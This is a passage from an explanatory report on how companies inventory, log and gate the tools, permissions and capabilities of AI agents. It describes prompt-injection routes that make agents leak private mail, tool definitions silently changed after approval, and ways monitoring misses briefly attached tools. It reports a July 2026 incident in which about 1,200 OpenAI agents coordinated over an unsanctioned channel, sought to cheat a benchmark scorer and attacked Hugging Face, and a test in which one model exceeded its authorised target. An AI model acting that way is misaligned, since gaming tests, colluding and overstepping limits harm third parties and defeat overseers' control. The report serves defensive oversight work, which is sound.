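Repeated scans can still miss a tool that is attached only briefly. If the agent attached the tool for 30 minutes every day, at random times, daily scans would have a 47% chance of detecting it at least once in a month. If a scheduled task attached the tool at two o'clock every night and the scan always ran at noon, the company would never detect it. Scanning at random times would at least give the company a chance of doing so.

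The alternative to periodic scanning is to write a log entry whenever the agent connects to a server. The entry could contain the time, the server's address and self-reported version, and a hash of the tool list. A tool that is available for only 30 minutes would leave the same trace as one that stays for a year, and the delay between a connection and its record would be almost zero. Logging can also be less work. If a company has 200 agents that each make 20 connections a day, it will get 4,000 short entries a day, whereas scanning every agent each half hour would take 9,600 scans.

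The July revision of the protocol abolished the exchange of messages that used to open each connection, so there is no longer a formal moment of connection to log. The natural points to log are now when the host fetches a tool list and when it calls a tool. Logging only the calls would miss a dangerous tool that the agent has but has not yet used, while logging only the lists would miss how the agent uses its tools.

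The revision also makes logging easier. Model Context Protocol now requires requests to remote servers to include the tool's name in a header, outside the message body. A company that routes its agents' traffic through a gateway program can therefore record which tools the agents call without reading the message body.

A gateway can monitor only the traffic that passes through it. Tools inside the harness and servers on the agent's own computer do not need the network, so the host has to log them. An employee who runs an unapproved agent on a laptop may bypass both the host and the gateway.

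With a complete log, a company could see which tools the agent had at any past moment, including the 30 minutes that a daily scan would miss. That would be valuable after an attack. But the log would have recorded the malicious version of postmark-mcp as a normal email tool, and it would not have stopped any emails.

### AI-BOMs that use runtime data

In *Execution-bound advisory automation for agentic AI*, Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026) propose combining an inventory with a record of what the agent does. Small monitoring programs run beside the agent and record which tools it calls, which libraries it loads, where it connects and what privileges it has. The system compares these records with the SBOM and the AI-BOM. It marks a vulnerability as "affected" only if the faulty component is in the inventory and the monitors have observed the conditions an attacker would need. It then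 issues a signed VEX statement, which others can check by repeating the run under the recorded conditions.

This would automate some of the checking that suppliers now have to do by hand for VEX. The tests used about 10,000 component entries, 62% from real software and the rest artificial. The best version of the system had a precision of 96% and found 92% of the vulnerabilities that counted as affected. Ordinary matching of components to known flaws had a precision of 71%.

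These figures are less impressive than they look, because the researchers had no independent list of correct answers. They applied their own rules to decide which vulnerabilities were affected, then measured how closely machine-learning models agreed with those rules. They disclose this and describe the result as a measure of consistency. A rule that was wrong about real attacks could still have scored well.

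The system's treatment of missing evidence is a bigger concern. When the researchers deleted some of the monitoring data, the rules tended to return "not affected". When wrong, that result is more dangerous for a security team than a false alarm, though the paper describes it as conservative. If the invoice agent's web tool has a flaw that matters only when it connects to an outside site, the flaw will count as "not affected" until the monitors record the first such connection.

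The figures also concern known vulnerabilities, not new capabilities. To test whether a runtime AI-BOM can keep up with a changing agent, researchers could attach tools, rewrite descriptions, plant memory entries and replace the model at random times, without telling the people who run the inventory. They would then record how many of the changes appeared in the inventory, and how soon. The experiment would take fairly little effort, since the researchers would already know what they had changed and when.

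## Does a list of components show what an agent can do?

A component list shows only part of what an agent can do. It can show a new tool, but the tool's danger depends on what else the agent has. An agent can also become more capable while its components stay the same. One model scored 70% on a benchmark in one harness and 100% in another. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began working together through a service they already had permission to use. An inventory that records what agents are allowed to do covers more of these gains than a component list does, but it would probably not have shown either of these two.

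### Combinations of tools

An agent with ten tools has 45 possible pairs of tools (10 × 9 ÷ 2). An eleventh tool adds one line to the inventory, but it adds ten pairs and raises the number of groups of three from 120 to 165. Nobody will review 165 groups by hand for every agent, and nearly all of them would be harmless.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warned against the best-known dangerous combination of abilities: access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send information out. Willison, a software developer, coined the term "prompt injection" for attacks that exploit the mixing of trusted and untrusted text. The model receives the owner's instructions, emails and web pages as one sequence of text, and cannot reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from those it should not.

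Take a simplified invoice agent whose mailbox holds only confidential mail from colleagues. It could also have a tool that reads web pages and a tool that sends messages. With any two of these abilities, an outsider cannot use the agent to steal the mail:

- **Private mail and messages.** The agent could send the mail to an outsider, but no outsider can tell it to.
- **Private mail and web pages.** A malicious page could tell the agent to pass on the mail, but the agent has no way to send it.
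- **Web pages and messages.** A malicious page could make the agent send messages, but the agent has no confidential mail to put in them.

With all three, a page that the agent opens to check a supplier's address can make it send confidential mail to a stranger.

The actual invoice agent has this combination with fewer tools. Its mail reader provides both private data and text from strangers, because anyone can write to the mailbox. The web tool can send data out, even if its description mentions only reading, because the agent writes the address of every page it requests and an address can carry information. Willison considers the ways a tool might leak data almost limitless, and counts loading an image among them. The engineer who added the web tool therefore completed the combination without adding anything that looked like a way to send messages.

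A single tool can have all three abilities. Willison's example is the official MCP server of GitHub, a site where developers store code. The server could read public problem reports that anyone can file, look into private projects, and propose code changes that exposed what it had found in those projects. An inventory would have listed the server as one component, so there would have been no pairs of components to check.

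Labelling each tool with the three abilities is more useful than counting combinations. Ten tools need 30 yes-or-no answers, and an eleventh needs three more. Software can then flag any agent whose tools together have all three abilities. This largely solves the arithmetic problem, but only for combinations somebody has already recognised as dangerous. It also depends on whoever fills in the labels realising that a tool for reading web pages can send data out.

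Such a rule would flag many useful agents, since an assistant that reads and answers mail has all three abilities by design. A company could keep the combination and try to filter out malicious instructions, but Willison distrusts filters advertised as stopping 95% of attacks. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting past such a filter, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰).

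Willison reports that when researchers found such leaks in commercial products, the makers usually fixed them by blocking the route by which data left. The company could do the same by letting the web tool reach only an official register of companies. That would remove most of the danger, but a component list would show the same web tool before and after the change. The list can therefore overstate what an agent can do as well as understate it.

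### Combinations across agents

Two agents can be dangerous together even if neither is dangerous alone. Wang and colleagues, who built the inventory generator AgentFlow, give the example of a research agent that can search the web and hand tasks to a second agent, which can send email. The two also share a memory. A list of each agent's tools would show two fairly modest agents, but the handover lets text from a web page influence what the second agent sends. In the example, a person must approve each email, so whether the combination is dangerous also depends on this approval rule, which is not a component in the ordinary sense.

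The researchers used AgentFlow to search 5,399 agent programs for routes by which untrusted text could reach a powerful tool, and found 238. At most about 4% of the programs had such a route. AgentFlow records every route a program's structure permits, without predicting which ones the model will take, so some of the 238 may never be used in practice.

Even a complete plain list of components would miss all of these routes, because each route is a connection between components. The "shared memory" entry on the invoice agent's list would be much more informative if it included the facts that the complaints agent can write to that memory and that strangers can send messages to the complaints agent.

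### The same model in a different harness

The harness can change what an agent achieves even if its model and tools stay the same. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so an agent has to work out the rules and goal by playing. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the benchmark's standard harness and 100% in one adapted to OpenAI's models. ARC Prize's *Results*, published by the foundation that runs the benchmark, dates the 100% score to 17 November 2026.

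ARC Prize explained the two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an account of an earlier model. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model has to decide what to write in the notes it carries through the game. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize treats the standard harness as a test of how models compare under equal conditions, and the adapted harness as a test of how well a model does with the features its maker built for it.

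The table gives GPT-6 Astra's scores at each level of "reasoning effort", a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize's headline comparison uses the best score in each harness, 62.7% and 99.9%, but these scores come from different effort settings. When both harnesses use the "high" setting, the gap is larger, at 45 points. Raising effort from low to maximum more than triples the score in the standard harness but barely changes it in the adapted one. Even if an inventory had recorded the harness and the effort setting, a reader could not have predicted these scores without a test.

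Faisal reports a similar gap for a non-OpenAI model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 49.8% in the standard harness and 97.5% in an adapted one. The same model name and version, the core of any AI-BOM, can therefore correspond to a wide range of abilities.

If the improvement comes in a new release of the harness, an SBOM will show a new version number, as it would for a small fix. If someone only changes a setting, the SBOM will stay the same. In July 2026, OpenAI showed that changing settings could improve the score of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the model had scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* attributes the increase to preserving that reasoning and condensing old material. ARC Prize replied that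 it uses a standard setup to keep comparisons fair. That makes sense for a benchmark, but a company that deploys an agent needs to know how the model performs in the company's own harness.

A company could easily make such a change without thinking of it as a new capability. On the games that GPT-6 Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapted one. Providers usually charge by the token, a small unit of text, so whoever switched on the adapted harness might reasonably describe it as a way to cut costs.

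Skill at games is not the same as skill at handling payments, and a better harness does not give an agent new permissions. But people often approve an agent partly because of what it fails to do. Suppose the company's testers found that the invoice agent lost track of its work after about 20 steps, and they gave it broad access to the payments database because it seemed unable to do anything complicated. A harness that preserved the model's reasoning could immediately make that assumption false, while the entries for the model, the tools and the permissions stayed the same.

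Some harnesses also let the model build tools for itself. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in a research harness called PRO-LONG, which lets the model run its own code in an enclosed space called a sandbox. For one maze game, the model wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the movements of patrols. ARC Prize saw no sign that the model tried to leave the sandbox.

An inventory made before the game would have listed one tool, the sandbox. The same applies to any agent with a command line, because that single entry covers every program the agent can write or run. An agent with 20 narrow tools may well be less capable than one with only a command line.

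### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill, intending each to work alone. Two researchers from the AI evaluator METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of the agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's own report did not include the number of attackers, but the company confirmed METR's figure, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

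Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and began looking for a way to cheat. All the agents had permission to install software from a shared internal package store. The store did not keep its users' activity separate, so some agents noticed others and started leaving messages. The first message on the main board dates from the evening of 8 July. More than 50 agents had joined within a few hours, and by the afternoon of 11 July most of those active on the board were taking part in the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked.

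Wijk and colleagues report that the agents reached some milestones that none could have reached alone, often because individual agents ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk and shared what they learned. One agent did much of the coordination. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to it. The group's knowledge could also outlast any one agent. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) recounts that the coordinator had inherited the work of the board's founder, an agent that was running out of computing budget.

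An inventory would probably not have shown this change. An SBOM or AI-BOM for one of these agents would probably have been the same on 11 July as on 8 July, with the same model, harness and package store. A list of permissions would also have been the same, because the agents could post messages using only their permission to install packages. An entry for contact with other agents would most likely have read "none", because OpenAI intended them to have no contact. That entry would have been correct at first but wrong a few hours later, even though nobody had edited anything.

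Comparing the agents' inventories might have helped, because the package store entry would have shown that thousands of supposedly separate agents used the same service. A reviewer could then have asked whether that service kept them apart. This is much easier than checking agents in pairs, since even 1,200 agents make 719,400 pairs. But the comparison would have revealed only that a connection was possible. To see when the agents began using it, a reviewer would have needed records of their activity, such as their messages and transcripts of their work.

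The incident involved capable hacking agents on hacking tasks, and an invoice agent is much less likely to behave this way. The investigators' numbers are also approximate, because they had more than a thousand very long transcripts and delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Neither limitation affects the point about inventories, which depends only on the agents having communicated through a service they were allowed to use.

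After the incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its intended scope when given a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI made both the models and the test, and good behaviour in one test does not guarantee it elsewhere. Still, an inventory would record a switch between these two models as a change of name, which would not show which model was more likely to overstep.

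### What AgentRiskBOM records

Dutta and Moharir designed AgentRiskBOM to record what an agent may do and to link to an SBOM and an AI-BOM for the rest. It has ten groups of fields. The last column of the table shows their values for the invoice agent after several changes.

| Group | What it records | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Owner, purpose, version and importance to the business | The accounts department owns it, and it prepares payments |
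| Model | Provider, version, where the model runs | A hosted model, under the name the provider uses |
| Prompts | Hashes of the instructions, control over changes, which inputs to trust | Mail from outside the company is untrusted |
| Tools | Source, description, permissions, side effects and a risk tier | A mail reader, a payments database and a web tool |
| Memory and data | Data sources, sensitivity and how long the agent keeps data | Confidential payment records and a lasting memory |
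| Orchestration | Framework, maximum number of steps, access to code, browser and network | Web access, but no running of code |
| Autonomy and authority | Level of autonomy, approval rules, emergency stop | A clerk releases payments of 500 euros or more |
| Other agents | Delegation, shared memory, which agents trust one another | The complaints agent can write to the memory |
| Audit | Which activities the company logs | Tool calls, but not additions to memory |
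| Provenance | Who or what made the record, when, and a signature | A program generated it at the last release |

The person or program filling in the record can mark a field as unknown, not applicable or inherited from another inventory. A company does not have to disclose its secret instructions or passwords.

Dutta and Moharir filled in the record for 13 open-source agents, including coding agents such as Aider and OpenHands, agents that answer questions from a collection of documents, and multi-agent systems such as AutoGen. They also wrote 52 risk scenarios in 14 categories, including memory leakage, misuse of passwords and missing approval. They counted a category as visible if the inventory had the fields a reviewer would need to notice the risk. For example, the fields for an unsafe action in the outside world are the tool's side effects and the approval rules.

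By this measure, AgentRiskBOM made 100% of the relevant risk categories visible, compared with 10.5% for an inventory like an SBOM and 20.9% for one like an AI-BOM.

The accompanying software also calculates a risk score out of 100 from six inputs, including the agent's autonomy, the sensitivity of its data and the risk tier of its most powerful tool. AutoGPT, an agent that works with little supervision, scored highest at 71. To check the score, Dutta and Moharir calculated a second one with different weights. The two scores put the agents in a broadly similar order (a correlation of 0.73) but gave the same risk label, such as "moderate" or "high", in only 46% of cases. A company that reviewed only agents labelled "high" could therefore review different agents depending on the formula. The researchers recommend using the score to decide what to look at first, not to certify an agent.

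An input based on the highest tool tier can miss combinations. A modest web tool may complete Willison's combination without being the agent's most powerful tool, so that input would not change. Another input, the agent's exposure to the outside world, would probably rise. The record contains the information needed to check for the combination directly, but someone would have to write the rule.

### 33 changes out of 33

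Dutta and Moharir tested whether the record could reveal capability drift by making up to three random changes to each agent's record, 33 in total. The changes included adding tools, widening permissions, increasing autonomy, switching off logs, removing approval steps and changing the model's provider. The software compared the old and new versions, found all 33 changes and classified each correctly.

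This result is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers made the changes in the record itself. A program that compares two structured files should find every difference between them. The test left out the harder step of recording changes made to the running agent. If an engineer adds a web tool and nobody updates the record, the software will compare two identical files and find nothing. If a company's records capture 60% of the changes to its agents, a perfect comparison will find 60% of them.

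The visibility figures have a similar problem. Dutta and Moharir chose the risk categories, decided which fields each one needed, and designed the format to contain them, so a score of 100% was nearly certain. The low scores for the other inventories are more informative, because an SBOM has no fields for approval rules or the scope of a password, and adding more detail about libraries would not change that. But the percentages depend on the choice of categories, and a set with more risks from faulty libraries or badly sourced training data would have brought the scores closer together.

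Calling a risk "visible" also doesn't show that anyone noticed it. A better test would give separate groups of reviewers an SBOM, an AI-BOM or an AgentRiskBOM for the same agents, then count the dangerous features each group found. Some of the records should contain errors, as some will in practice.

Dutta and Moharir claim complete detection only for changes that the record represents, which they call "the intended scope of a deployment gate over declared agent authority". They acknowledge that incomplete records can hide risks, and they want other controls, including monitoring, used alongside theirs. They also argue that many dangerous changes appear in an agent's configuration before they lead to an incident.

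This is a good defence of AgentRiskBOM as a check before release, when a developer submits a new version of an agent with its record. It is less convincing for changes between releases.

A company could reduce the problem by having the harness load only the tools listed in the record. An engineer who wanted to add a web tool would then have to declare it first. The harness could also take the 500-euro limit from the record. This would make the record accurate for anything the harness controls, but it still wouldn't show that a remote tool had begun to behave differently, or that agents were using a package store to talk to each other.

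Dutta and Moharir also scored how well investigators could reconstruct an incident from each agent's logs and other records. Coding agents averaged 34.6 out of 100, and the document agents averaged only 21. This finding is less prominent in the study than the 33 detections, but it may be more useful. The low scores are worrying because some capability gains leave traces only in such logs.

### Sorting the gains

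The table sorts capability gains by the least demanding kind of evidence that would reveal them. It optimistically assumes that the component list and the authority record are accurate and up to date.

| Change in the agent | Evidence that would reveal it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A new web tool | Component list | The tool is a new entry |
| A different model under a new name | Component list | The model's entry changes |
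| A memory shared with another agent | Component list | The memory is a new entry |
| Small payments without the clerk | Authority record | Only the approval rule changes |
| A more powerful password for the same database | Authority record | The database connection looks the same |
| Permission to delegate tasks to an agent already on the list | Authority record | Both agents were there before |
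| A setting that preserves the model's reasoning | Testing | The permissions do not change, but performance does |
| A different model under the old name | Testing | The customer's records stay the same |
| A remote tool that behaves differently under the same description | Testing or watching | The saved tool list stays the same |
| An old permission that the agent uses for a new purpose | Watching | The permission itself is unchanged |
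| Contact between agents through a shared service | Watching | Every agent already had access to the service |

The table covers only whether a change would be noticed. Judging how much the change matters can still require a test or knowledge of what else the agent can access.

More detailed inventories could reveal some capability gains that currently take a test to detect. For example, if a company added a field for whether the harness preserves the model's reasoning, the inventory would show any change in that setting. A company could not add a similar field for unforeseen uses of a permitted service, because whoever designed the field would have to foresee them.

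A component list's usefulness to a company depends on how often each kind of change happens there, which none of these studies measured. The company could find out with fairly little work by reviewing the past year's known changes to its agents and noting what would have revealed each one. If most were new tools, a component list would be a good place to start, but repeated tests would be a better use of time if most were new models under old names. The review would miss changes that nobody had noticed, which are likely to come mostly from the bottom half of the table.

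## Does a recorded change get reviewed or stopped?

Often, nobody acts on a recorded change. To stop it, a company needs a control that blocks a new or altered tool until someone approves it. Evidence from conventional software suggests that requiring organisations to act helps. US federal agencies had deadlines for fixing a short list of dangerous flaws, and the share they fixed on time was about 15 percentage points higher than at other organisations. Nobody appears to have published a comparable figure for AI agents.

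Suppose an engineer adds the web tool to the invoice agent, and the company's inventory shows it within seconds. If the inventory only records the change, the agent can use the tool immediately, and the company is exposed until someone reads the entry and acts on it. With a gate, the agent doesn't get the tool until a reviewer approves it. A slow reviewer then delays the engineer's work but doesn't prolong the exposure, so a gate is much safer than an inventory alone.

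### How a gate works

MCP clients usually ask users to approve a tool once, and often identify it by name. *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for making tool definitions verifiable, gives the example of a tool called Daily Wallpaper. After users approve the tool, its provider changes it to also search their documents for financial files and upload them. The provider keeps the same name and version number, so the client doesn't ask for approval again.

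A gate can avoid this by approving the exact text of a tool's definition, a method known as hash pinning:

1. A reviewer reads each tool's name, description and schema, and the company stores a hash of all three along with the server's address.
2. Whenever the host fetches the server's tool list, it computes the hashes again before the model sees the list.
3. If a hash matches, the host offers the tool to the model. If a hash is new or different, the host either refuses the tool outright or withholds it and asks a reviewer.
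4. Before approving a change, the company tests the agent with the changed tool, in a copy of the system that cannot pay anyone.
5. The host logs the old and new definitions, the decision, who made it and why.

The company must prepare the text the same way each time, because an extra space changes the hash. When Bharti compared stored hashes with current descriptions in the official MCP registry, 34 of 781 apparent changes were only differences in spacing.

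Suppose the invoice agent's payments server adds a tool that exports every supplier's bank details. The host finds no approved hash for this tool and withholds it, but the agent can still use the tools it already had. If the server's operator instead adds an optional bank account field to the existing payments tool, that tool's hash changes and the host withholds it. The reviewer can see the new field and might approve the tool on the condition that the host removes the field from every request.

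A gate like this checks only what the company has hashed. It would miss new code behind an unchanged definition, as in the malicious update to postmark-mcp. It would also miss an administrator's decision to let the agent release small payments without the clerk, unless the company had hashed that setting too.

An allow-list names the permitted tools or servers and excludes all others. It is simpler, but weaker if it contains only names. In 89 days, Bharti recorded 778 cases of a server's name disappearing from the registry and later returning. An allow-list of names would have accepted all of them without a check, including 43 in which the server's record had changed in the meantime. Most of the disappearances were probably brief technical faults, and the registry ties each name to a verified account or domain, which makes it hard for a stranger to take one over.

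### The cost of harmless updates

Suppose the operator corrects a spelling mistake in the payments tool's description. The hash changes just as it would after an attack, so the host withholds the tool. If this happens on a Friday evening, the agent can't prepare payments until a reviewer returns on Monday.

The reviewer cannot safely ignore changes to the wording of a tool's description, because the model reads it to decide when and how to use the tool. Even well-meant changes to tools can make an agent perform worse. Liu and colleagues tested 12 models on 201 tasks, using both the original tools from 123 servers and versions that an AI model had altered to imitate real updates. With the altered tools, performance fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding or modifying tools caused most of the decline, while removing redundant ones had almost no effect. Newer models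 may adapt better, but these results are a good reason to test an agent after an update even when nobody suspects it is malicious.

Those tests can require many trials to catch rare failures. If a new description makes the invoice agent obey a malicious email 5% of the time, the company needs about 60 test emails to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95).

The number of reviews depends on what the company hashes and how many agents share a server. Bharti found that about 39 descriptions changed per day among some 19,000 registry entries, or 0.2% of entries. On a typical day, 1.47% of entries had a change in at least one field, including version numbers. The table applies these rates to a hypothetical company with 200 agents, each using five servers from a pool of 100, so each server has ten agents on average.

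| What the company hashes | Changes a month | Hours if it reviews each change once | Hours if it reviews each change for every agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The description only | 6 | 3 | 30 |
| The whole registry entry | 44 | 22 | 220 |

The hours are based on 30 minutes per review and leave out testing. Reviewing a change once per server takes far fewer hours, but a tool that is harmless in most agents may be dangerous in another. The company could use software to identify the agents with access to private data or payments, and review the change separately only for each of those agents.

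These rates are a rough guide, because registry descriptions are limited to 100 characters and are separate from the tool definitions that a gate would check. Definitions are usually longer, so they may well change more often. Bharti also found that, in a group of servers followed from their arrival, descriptions changed about five times as often in the first week as in the tenth. A company that avoided new servers would probably have fewer changes to review.

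To keep reviewers from approving everything out of habit, the company could also let minor changes through automatically. It could identify these changes from the safety annotations that MCP lets developers add to a tool, such as a label for tools that only read data. But *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) found that 58.8% of the tools on 400 randomly drawn servers had no such annotations, compared with 41.5% in a hand-picked sample. Developers also write the annotations themselves, so a malicious one could label a dangerous tool as harmless. Comparing schemas, as *SchemaCaps* proposes, is a sounder way to sort changes because it examines which requests the tool accepts.

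### A short list with deadlines

In conventional software, CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities is an example of a record that people must act on. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, a directive from November 2021, ordered civilian federal agencies to fix every flaw in the catalogue by a deadline, normally two weeks, or six months for flaws with CVE numbers from before 2021. Agencies had to report their progress, and CISA granted no waivers. An agency that could not fix a system in time had to take that system off the network. But the directive did not penalise agencies that missed a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

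CISA keeps the catalogue short by adding a flaw only if it has a CVE number, attackers are known to have exploited it, and a remedy exists. It estimates that attackers have exploited fewer than 4% of all known flaws. An agency still needs an inventory to find the affected software, but the catalogue determines which flaws to fix first and by when.

Two sources measured what happened next. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) used the security company Bitsight's internet scans of more than a million organisations, which could detect only about a fifth of the flaws in the catalogue. *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000* (Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley, 2023) gave CISA's own figures.

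| Comparison | Edwards | Goldstein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Listed flaws against unlisted flaws | Median repair time of 174 days, against 621 | Average repair time nine days shorter, or 36 days shorter for internet-facing flaws |
| Federal agencies against other organisations | Agencies fixed 63% more listed flaws by the deadline | The share of listed flaws exposed for 45 days or more fell by 72% at agencies and 31% elsewhere |

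Bitsight and CISA both found that organisations fix listed flaws sooner, by 447 days in Bitsight's data and nine days in CISA's. They observed different organisations and used different averages, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of the effect of listing a flaw.

Listed flaws were also more severe in Bitsight's sample, where nearly 60% had the highest severity rating, compared with 30% of unlisted flaws. Severity cannot explain the whole gap in repair speed, though, because organisations fixed the most severe listed flaws 2.6 times as fast as equally severe unlisted ones. For medium-severity flaws, being listed made almost no difference to repair speed. News of real attacks might explain some of the remaining gap. The catalogue's entry rule might too, because it admits only flaws that have a remedy, and some unlisted flaws may have had none.

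The comparison between federal agencies and other organisations is more informative, because both groups were fixing flaws from the same list but only the agencies were required to fix them. The 63% is a relative difference, and the absolute difference averages about 15 percentage points. For the most severe flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies fixed only 53.6% on time, compared with 34.2% for other organisations.

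Even this difference may have causes other than the duty. Edwards found that larger organisations fix flaws faster, and a federal agency is probably larger than the average organisation in the scans. Agencies also had a dashboard that marked the listed flaws on their systems.

CISA's comparison of 72% with 31% helps here because it measures change over time, so lasting differences between the groups, such as size, matter less. The second group was state and local governments and critical infrastructure operators that had enrolled in CISA's scanning service. They were told about their flaws but had no duty to fix them. One reading is that being told about flaws helped and that a duty to fix them helped more. However, CISA was assessing its own programme, and Goldstein and colleagues don't give the two groups' starting levels.

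A short list can leave out many exploited flaws. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) tested a policy of fixing only the flaws in the catalogue as of December 2022. About 53% of the fixes would have been for flaws that attackers were exploiting, but they would have covered only 5.9% of the exploited flaws in the data. A list based on Metasploit, a public collection of attack tools, would have covered 14.9%, and a larger share of its fixes would have been for exploited flaws.

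Organisations with no duty to follow the catalogue have recently done worse. CyberScoop reports that more than 13,000 organisations studied by the telecoms company Verizon fully fixed only 26% of the catalogue's flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Few of these organisations can be federal agencies. They also had more listed flaws to fix than before, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean they tried less hard.

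In June 2026, CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) began sorting flaws more finely, basing the urgency of a fix on whether the system is open to the public, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether attackers can automate the whole attack, and how much control they would gain. ExecutiveGov reports that the new directive revokes the 2021 one. The email security company Paubox reports that at one large agency CISA analysed, only 1% of flaws needed a fix within three days and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade.

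A company could sort changes to its agents in a similar way. For the invoice agent, it might block any new way to send data out, any payment without the clerk and any access to a command line, and have someone review other changes within a month. CISA can wait for evidence of real attacks before it lists a flaw, but the company would have to guess which changes are dangerous, and it would probably miss some, as the catalogue does.

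### What OpenAI's rules require

OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* describes an allow-list for companies that connect their own tools to ChatGPT. Only administrators and owners can publish a custom app, which then appears in the company's list of approved apps. OpenAI asks them to review its safety warnings before publishing, especially for apps that can change data, but makes the company responsible for checking that the server is safe.

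Custom apps also have something close to a pinned definition. According to a reply in *MCP App updates / notification*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, ChatGPT uses a "frozen" snapshot of an approved app's tools. When the developer changes a tool, an administrator has to refresh the list and publish the app again. But ChatGPT doesn't notify administrators that an app needs review, so a change could wait a long time. If the tool's new version no longer accepts the old requests, users get errors in the meantime.

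The snapshot fixes only the tool's description. According to another forum thread, *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, requests still go to the developer's live server, so the tool's behavior can change while the approved description stays the same.

The same review step also holds back harmless updates. In *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin* (jbrodriguez), a developer made a small change to one description and found that it did not appear in ChatGPT, even after reinstalling the plugin. Someone replied that this was expected because ChatGPT stores the reviewed version.

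OpenAI may since have relaxed this rule for its public directory. According to an undated OpenAI developer page, ChatGPT picks up changes to a published server automatically, and eligible updates go live once they pass automated checks. That would avoid delays like the one jbrodriguez experienced, but safety would depend heavily on what the automated checks can detect.

Companies can also control how an app runs. OpenAI offers permission levels that range from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions", and it logs every app call for business customers. Having a clerk approve the invoice agent's payments works like "Always ask". Under "Allow all actions", the log would record a bad payment but not prevent it.

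This is all stated policy, which doesn't show how often administrators read a changed definition before they republish it, or whether companies with stricter settings have fewer incidents. OpenAI could probably measure the first from its own records, for example by counting how many administrators approve an update within seconds of opening it.

Large AI developers also publish safety frameworks, typically promising to test for dangerous abilities before releasing a new or much more capable model. These tests mainly concern the model. A customer who gives the invoice agent a web tool has changed the agent but not the model, so the developer has no reason to repeat its tests and probably never learns of the change. The customer has to decide which changes are big enough to test again.

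### Asking permission for every action

A gate on tool definitions decides which tools an agent gets. Some researchers want a further gate on what it does with them. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, describe a system in which an agent must ask a separate service for permission before each action. They work for Aurite AI, the company that is developing it. The five "primitives" are the functions they consider necessary:

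- **Discovery** finds out which agents exist.
- **Identity** proves which agent is making a request.
- **Governance** decides whether the agent may take the action.
- **Attestation** keeps a record of the decision that outsiders can check.
- **Supply chain** tracks what the agent is made of and whether that has changed.

This kind of service can check the details of a request as well as the tool's name. It could let the invoice agent prepare a payment to a supplier's usual account but refuse one to a new account. It refuses any type of action that nobody has defined and records the attempt, so the company learns what its agents are trying to do. The record has one row per type of action, because a refused agent may retry so often that separate entries would fill the database.

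The supply-chain function is the one closest to a component inventory, and it is not yet part of this system. Aurite AI has separate tools that analyse an agent's components, but the service that grants permission does not consult them, so a change in components has no effect on what the agent may do. Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge that if somebody replaced an agent's software with a malicious version, the agent would still prove its identity, make permitted requests and leave an accurate record.

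Discovery is also incomplete. The company has written software that scans code for agents, but nothing runs it yet. Without discovery, a registry of approved agents will miss any that nobody declares. Oswal and Cadeddu propose comparing several sources, such as code, running programs and issued passwords, and investigating any differences. A program that uses a valid password but doesn't appear in anyone's code would be a good one to investigate first.

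The paper acknowledges several costs. Every action has to wait for a decision, and each agent needs an extra program to prove its identity, which the paper calls the biggest obstacle to adoption so far. If the permission service fails, every agent that depends on it stops. A service that worked 99.9% of the time would still halt the invoice agent for about 43 minutes a month. Letting agents continue during a failure would avoid this, but an attacker could then bypass the permission check by making the service fail.

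The system runs in a few private pilots, and Oswal and Cadeddu report no measured outcomes. They accept that simpler checks inside the agent's own software are enough if its actions are few and fixed, it deals with no outside parties, and nobody else will need proof of what it did. The invoice agent meets only the first condition, because it reads strangers' mail and an auditor may want to see why it prepared a payment.

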